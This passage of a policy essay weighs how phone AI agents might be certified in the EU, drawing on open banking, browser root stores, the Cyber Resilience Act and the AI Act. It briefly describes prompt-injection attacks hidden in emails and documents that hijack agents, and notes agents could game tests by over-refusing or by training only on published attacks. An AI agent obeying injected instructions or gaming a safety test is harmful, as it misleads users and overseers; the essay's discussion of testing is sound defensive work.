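The European Court of Auditors traces much of the trouble to the law's design. Banks can't charge for access, so they have little reason to make it work well. The European Commission assumed in 2013 that the cost to banks would be minimal, but experts later estimated that the interfaces cost about €2.2 billion to build and €0.3 billion a year to run. The law also set no common technical standard, so companies had to work with interfaces that differed from bank to bank.

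Britain had a dedicated body write one standard, at first for its nine largest banks, and publish monthly performance figures. By the end of 2021, about 7% of British consumers used open banking, versus under 5% in the EU. The auditors warn that user numbers are unreliable, and the gap is too small to prove that the British design caused it. But the monthly figures at least let outsiders see which banks' connections were slow or often broken.

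Google could likewise accept every valid certificate and still give rival agents a slow or awkward connection. The EU's measures forbid this, but outsiders will see few of Google's progress reports.

Repairing a weak design takes a long time. The EU's replacement for PSD2 includes a list of prohibited obstacles, according to PwC Legal. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted their position on the replacement by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but that the European Parliament still had to vote. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that countries will then have 21 months to put the package's directive into national law. Companies will have waited about eight years from the EBA's opinion for the full repair.

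### Browsers share the rules but keep the last word

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site is the real one at the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A careless authority could give a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, so each browser trusts only the authorities on a list called a root store.

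Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) sets out how a certificate authority gets onto Chrome's list. The authority must follow the Baseline Requirements, which an industry forum of browser makers and certificate authorities writes by consensus. No single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to them. Outside auditors inspect the authority under one of two recognised schemes, and it must disclose its policies in a shared database. Google then decides "at its sole discretion" whether to include or remove the authority.

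In this arrangement, others set the standard and do much of the checking, but the browser's owner still makes the final decision. Google has a possible conflict of interest here too, because it runs its own certificate authority.

In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. The two companies had two months' notice. Certificates issued by 31 July kept working, so existing websites didn't break immediately, and businesses could override the decision on computers they managed.

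Chunghwa Telecom told Focus Taiwan that Google went ahead even though the company had recently made the required changes and now complied fully. But it also said it expected to finish its compliance work by March 2026, which makes its claim of full compliance harder to accept. A Taiwanese official said the problem had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Google's stated reasons were indeed mostly about how reliably the two authorities followed rules and kept commitments, which are reasonable grounds for judging a company whose business depends on being trusted.

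The removal was less restrictive than blocking an agent on a phone would be. Safari and Edge continued to trust Chunghwa Telecom, so people could still visit the affected sites in another browser without a warning. An agent that loses access to Android has no other operating system to use on the same phone. The removal also didn't apply to Chrome on the iPhone, because Apple controls the operating system and doesn't let Chrome use its own root store, or list of trusted companies, there.

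### What EU product law asks of agents

For many products, from lifts to medical devices, EU law sets safety requirements and makes manufacturers show that their products meet them. Manufacturers can often do this "conformity assessment" themselves, but for riskier products they must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Standards bodies usually supply the technical details, and public authorities can order a dangerous product off the market.

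The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) extends this system to software. A manufacturer must limit its product's exposure to attack and ensure that the product processes only the data it needs, as Apple points out. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

Operating systems are classed as "important" products, in Class I. Their makers can assess their own products if they follow recognised European standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Class I also includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, so an assistant that controls a home's lights may face a stricter procedure than one that doesn't control a home but can transfer a user's money through other apps. Most ordinary apps fall outside the special classes,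 and their developers can assess them themselves.

The think-tank network EPICENTER proposes making deep access depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but for many agents the Act requires only a declaration by the developer. The timing is also a problem, because Google must open Android's features by 1 August 2027, four months before the Act's main duties begin. The proposal could still work if the EU added phone agents to the products that need an outside assessment.

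Apple points to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and protect those models against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind a company such as OpenAI that provides a model, but not a small grocery company that builds an agent on it.

The AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Ordering groceries is not on the list of high-risk uses, so neither law requires an independent laboratory to test whether a typical phone agent obeys a stranger's instructions.

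Notified bodies also have a mixed record. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A certifier that checks only a manufacturer's documents can miss a dangerous product, and could miss a dangerous agent in the same way.

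### Is there a test to certify against?

Most existing schemes for AI examine how a company works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets auditors certify that a company has a system for managing AI risks. ETSI's European baseline, which Google's security managers found too general for agents, is also largely a list of good practices. In December 2025, the security group OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for agents. Testers can use it to decide what to look for, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

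AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer. It combines an audit of a company's safeguards with repeated attacks on the agent. Because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also works on insurance for agents, it has a financial interest in whether certified agents cause losses, as well as in selling certificates. But AIUC-1 is aimed at businesses that buy agents, and a test for phones would also need planted messages, misleading buttons and attempts to move data from one app to another.

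Google's certification terms could fill this gap, but the EU's measures don't require them to. Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission can't measure conditions such as being "adequately hardened", so people will have to judge each case, which will be slow and sometimes inconsistent.

Researchers have already built much of what a behavioural test needs. Each phone task designed by Chen and colleagues defines a harm that software can check for afterwards. Apple cites a March 2026 study by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. It describes a public competition in which attacks hidden in ordinary emails and documents worked against all 13 leading models tested. Apple treats the result as evidence of danger, but such a competition could also give a certifier new attacks to use in its tests.

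A safety standard can't require agents to resist every attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Apple also cites, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. A standard could instead set a maximum success rate for attacks and the level of confidence a tester must reach. A tester would have to see an agent resist 299 attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% succeed. Software could run that many in a day, which a human reviewer couldn't do.

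The calculation holds only if the test attacks resemble real ones. If the certifier published every attack, developers could train their agents to resist only those. The certifier would have to keep some attacks secret and let skilled testers adapt them to each agent. It would also have to test agents on harmless tasks, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all requests, which would make it useless.

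To catch a company that misuses what its agent reads, a certifier needs to inspect the company's servers and review paperwork such as contracts and records of who has seen the data. Such audits and behavioural tests are useful for different harms, and a certificate should state which of them the agent has passed.

### Four ways to divide the work

Apple or Google could keep the whole decision, or keep it subject to an appeal they don't control. Independent certifiers could judge agents under a public standard, as auditors do for browsers, but their decisions would bind the platform owner. Or a public authority could license agents, as financial regulators license payment companies. China's network permits, which now cover preinstalled agents, already come close to such licensing.

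| | Owner decides | Owner decides, with independent appeal | Independent certifiers, public standard | Public licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in an emergency | Very fast | Very fast; the appeal comes later | Fast only if the owner or certifier can suspend an agent | Slow without special emergency powers |
| Expertise | Knows its own system best | The same, but the appeal body needs experts too | Good if several strong laboratories take part | Hard to recruit, though the state can demand information |
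| Conflict of interest | Severe | Smaller, but delay still helps the owner | Certifiers may want to please paying customers | No rival product; political pressure is possible |
| Cost to small developers | Low fees, but a refusal can end the business | Delay and legal costs | Repeated test fees | Application, insurance and waiting time |
| Accountability for mistakes | Weak unless a court steps in | The owner has to defend its reasons | Depends on whether certifiers are liable | Courts and elected politicians |

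Speed is the best argument for leaving some power with the owner. Suppose that on a Friday evening criminals find a sentence that makes the grocery agent send orders to their address. Google might notice the unusual pattern on thousands of phones and could cut off the agent within minutes. A licensing authority might not hear about it until Monday. But Google doesn't need the power to reject an agent permanently in order to stop it for a weekend. As with a bank that blocks a payment company, Google could act first, report its evidence at once and have somebody else decide whether the suspension continues. A short time limit would matter, because a six-month suspension is effectively a rejection.

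The power to suspend an agent quickly should also cover Gemini. Google can already switch Gemini off, but it would be judging its own product and would lose customers by suspending it. An outside certifier with the authority to order a suspension would be more likely to treat Gemini and a rival's agent alike.

An appeal helps most when the owner has made a clear mistake, such as confusing one app with another. It is less useful when the standard is vague. An appeal body can't easily overturn Google's view that an agent isn't "adequately hardened" if nobody has defined the phrase. A start-up may also run out of money before it wins its appeal.

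Laboratories that certify agents have their own conflict of interest. If developers pay them and can choose among them, the most lenient laboratory may attract the most business. A public body could instead assign agents to laboratories at random, publish how many agents each laboratory passes, and have a second laboratory retest some of them. Platform owners could also help check certified agents. Google, for example, has a strong incentive to find safety problems in a rival's agent, and users would benefit if it had to publish its evidence rather than simply refuse the agent.

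The cost of testing could keep small companies from taking part. In a hypothetical case where each test costs €20,000 and a company needs one at launch and four more that year because it changes its model, the total is €100,000. The grocery company, with 10,000 users, would pay €10 per user, while a company with 100 million users would pay a tenth of a cent. Shared standards would reduce the cost, since one certificate could be valid for both Android and iOS, just as website certificates work in several browsers. A certifier could also rerun only the automated attacks after a model change and review the company's policies only at the annual audit.

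A public authority could license the companies that make agents. It can check who owns a company, whether it has insurance and whether it has broken data protection law before, and it can punish the company if it lies. An authority is badly suited to approving every new model, because models change faster than these facts about a company do. Financial regulators avoid this problem by licensing the payment company rather than each version of its app. A similar system for agents could require a licence for the company and a technical certificate for the agent, although a small developer would then need both.

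Expertise is likely to be scarce in every arrangement. Apple complained that the Commission had not meaningfully involved the EU's cybersecurity agency or its data protection board in the April draft for Android. Both could help write a standard, but neither knows Android's code as well as Google does, so Google should help write it too. The browser forum shows that a company can help write rules without being able to exempt anyone, including itself. The group that writes the standard could also update it as attacks change, which answers EPICENTER's complaint that a specification written for today's assistants can't keep up with more autonomous ones.

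Nobody has yet settled who pays when a certified agent does harm. If a hijacked agent orders €500 of groceries for a stranger, the user could blame the agent's developer, the certifier, Google or the supermarket. Open banking has a clearer rule, under which the customer's bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment first and then recovers the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. This is one reason payment companies must have insurance. A similar rule for agents would get users their money back without making them work out whose software failed. It would be harder to apply to a leaked message, because a refund can't make the message private again.
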